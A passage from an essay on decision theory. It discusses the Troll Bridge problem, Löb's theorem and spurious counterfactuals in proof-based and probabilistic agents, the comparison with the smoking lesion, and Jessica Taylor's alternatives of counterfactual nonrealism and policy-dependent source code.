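| Take the stream | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes whichever action has the highest provable payoff. It reasons about its own code as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that I cross.
3. I can prove that the stream pays 0, so I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing pays at least 0.
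4. The two proofs about crossing together show that I don't cross. But my code shows that I do, so my logic is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
6. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove that crossing leads to −10, and it takes the stream. (Demski's version makes the two suppositions in the opposite order. A commenter objected that this uses Löb's theorem inside an assumption, which isn't valid in general. The order above avoids the problem.)

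Demski is troubled that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it should apparently be unsure, but doesn't object to its taking the stream. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. An agent that needs proof therefore can't prove that the bridge is safe.

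A version with probabilities shows the drawback more clearly. The agent chooses the action with the higher expected payoff and takes the stream if the two are tied. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule.

Suppose again that crossing provably leads to −10, and that the agent crosses. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, so the chicken rule must have made it cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing leads to −10, so the agent becomes certain of it and refuses to cross.

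The size of the possible loss makes no difference. If an explosion were worth −0.000001 and a safe crossing were still worth 10, crossing would be worthwhile at any chance of success above about one in ten million. The agent would still refuse, because the proof rules out success. Demski adds, without giving the proof, that one kind of agent that learns from experience might cross safely for a long time and then stop for good when it finds this argument.

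Earlier work on agents that must prove things about their actions met serious obstacles from Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead studies agents that maximise expected payoffs. This doesn't remove every such obstacle, because in the probabilistic bridge problem an agent that is certain of whatever it can prove may still find the argument against crossing.

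### Does the agent control its own logic?

Demski calls this "the real smoking lesion", because he was never satisfied with the usual version.

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| Act that the fault leads to | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm that the fault leads to | Cancer | An explosion |
| Reason for refusing | Smoking is a sign of the lesion | Crossing implies the inconsistency |

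An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) and the proof-searching agent both evaluate an act by adding it to what they already know and working out what follows. The proof-searching agent avoids the bridge as though crossing could make its logic inconsistent. But whether a system of axioms is consistent is a mathematical fact, even further beyond anyone's influence than a gene is.

A commenter objected to saying that the agent "controls" the consistency of its logic, since that consistency governs what the agent does. Another commenter described a man who jumps off a roof only if he can falsely prove that jumping is wise, and asked whether he chooses whether he is insane by choosing whether to jump. Presumably he doesn't, since the jump would only reveal the state of his reasoning.

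Demski replied that the agent behaves as if it had control, because it checks what its action implies and chooses accordingly. He wasn't claiming that implication is a kind of causation, or that the agent has any view on whether it is. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) make a similar complaint about followers of EDT.

This answers the complaint about the word, but it doesn't show that the agent chooses badly. Someone who one-boxes on a gene can also accept the description and ask what is wrong with behaving that way. One commenter argued that the first agent is right to stay off the bridge, because it would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which would mean it was inconsistent. Demski said some supporters of choosing by proof likewise find it reasonable for the agent to think it controls the consistency of its logic.

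Another commenter thought the agent's conditionals were right for an observer but wrong for the agent while it was deciding. An observer who knew the code and saw the agent start to cross should expect an explosion. Demski agreed, and compared the agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves but rejects it, reasoning that only poor players risk their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate.

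In the discussion that followed, Demski conceded that a player can reasonably expect more mistakes after a move that independent evidence suggests is bad. The reasoning goes wrong when the move looks bad only because the player expects mistakes to follow it. This distinction weakens the case for one-boxing in the genetic problem less than the comparison with the smoking lesion suggests, because one-boxers' evidence comes from a study of other people and doesn't depend on their having already rejected the other act.

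The probabilistic agent has no independent evidence against crossing, and Demski thinks its reasoning is plainly circular. It could apparently cross safely. He has defended EDT against arguments like the chess example, but says those defences don't work for Troll Bridge. He also sees no easy repair, because removing the chicken rule would make the misleading proofs possible again. He concedes that the problem may be too hard for any agent that reasons about itself this way.

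### Taylor's two alternatives

In both problems, the agent has to suppose that its fixed code produces an output it doesn't produce. Schwarz objected to FDT for the same reason. In 2020, Jessica Taylor described two ways to avoid such suppositions. She imagined a robot that learns its source code is "A", takes action X, and later confirms by simulation that A always outputs X in that situation. The robot remembers feeling that it could have taken action Y.

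Her first alternative is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that once the robot has chosen, there is no fact about what would have happened if it had taken Y. Before choosing, the robot doesn't know what A will output, so it can consider what each action implies.

This removes the impossible world, but the value of a choice now depends on who evaluates it. An observer with a faster computer may already know that the robot will take X. For that observer, "if it takes Y, it gets nothing" and "if it takes Y, it gets a fortune" are both true because the robot won't take Y. So the robot and the observer may disagree about whether X was a good choice, even if they want the same thing. This view also allows the misleading proof about the $10, because an agent that becomes sure of its action too early can prove anything about the alternatives. Taylor thought the view would probably need something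 like the chicken rule, and would then have trouble with Troll Bridge.

Her second alternative, which she preferred, is *policy-dependent source code*. A policy specifies an action for everything the robot might observe, and one piece of code can't produce two different policies. So if the robot had taken Y, its code would have been different, perhaps "B", and it would not have seen that its code was A. A proof that A outputs X is therefore no reason to think Y is bad, which is why Taylor thought the chicken rule would be unnecessary.

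This approach requires accepting a backtracking conditional about the chooser's makeup. If the robot had code B, its programmers must have written B, so something earlier must also have been different. This is only a weak claim in Lewis's sense, so it does not mean the robot can change its past. Taylor expected the approach to have a lot in common with EDT, since both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy.

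Taylor conceded that this account leaves the alternative code underdetermined. Countless programs output Y, and the account doesn't specify which one the robot would have had. She thought this often wouldn't matter in practice but was still a theoretical problem. It does matter for TMP3, the flag that Omega checks in place of a gene. Suppose the flag is "true" in 90% of one-boxing programs and 10% of two-boxing programs, and a two-boxing program evaluates what would have happened if it had taken one box.

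| Alternative code | TMP3 in the alternative | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| The same program, with only its final answer changed | Unchanged | Both boxes |
| A typical program that takes one box | "True" with a probability of 90% | One box |

A commenter proposed changing as little of the code as possible, and Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea. That version gives a definite answer about the flag, but only by assuming that the flag doesn't vary with the choice, which is the point in dispute.

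Demski had a different worry. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. The programs that would still go right may belong to unusual worlds, some of which pay far more for going right, say $100. An agent that imagines having such a program may go right to be like its counterpart in one of those worlds. Taylor replied that it is stranger still to imagine that a program built to maximise its payoff goes right when left pays more. She may be right, but the agent still needs a reason to ignore the counterpart's $100.

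### People and the $10

Demski and Garrabrant note that people have no trouble taking the $10, even when they know in advance that they will. When asked what would happen if they took the $5, they may think something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind, but this is harmless because the $5 still looks worse. The formal agent, by contrast, knows that it will take the $5, and its absurd conclusions are about the $10.

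People also don't know their own source code, and few search for proofs about their next action. The results about programs therefore don't show that a person who takes one box because of a gene is reasoning badly. That person relies on a stipulated link between genes and choices, while P is provable only because the agent would act on the proof. But anyone who defends one-boxing by saying that an act's implications are always a good guide to choice must explain why the agent should not take the $5.

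People may find the $10 so easy because they treat their choices as interventions, as participants did in the experiments. A person who imagines reaching for a bill and considers only what happens next doesn't use knowledge of which bill they are going to take, so no misleading conditional can arise. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes a similar restriction for programs, that the value of an option shouldn't include information inferred from having chosen it. For a person at the boxes, this would exclude the news about the gene and, if applied strictly, the news that an exact copy is making the same choice.
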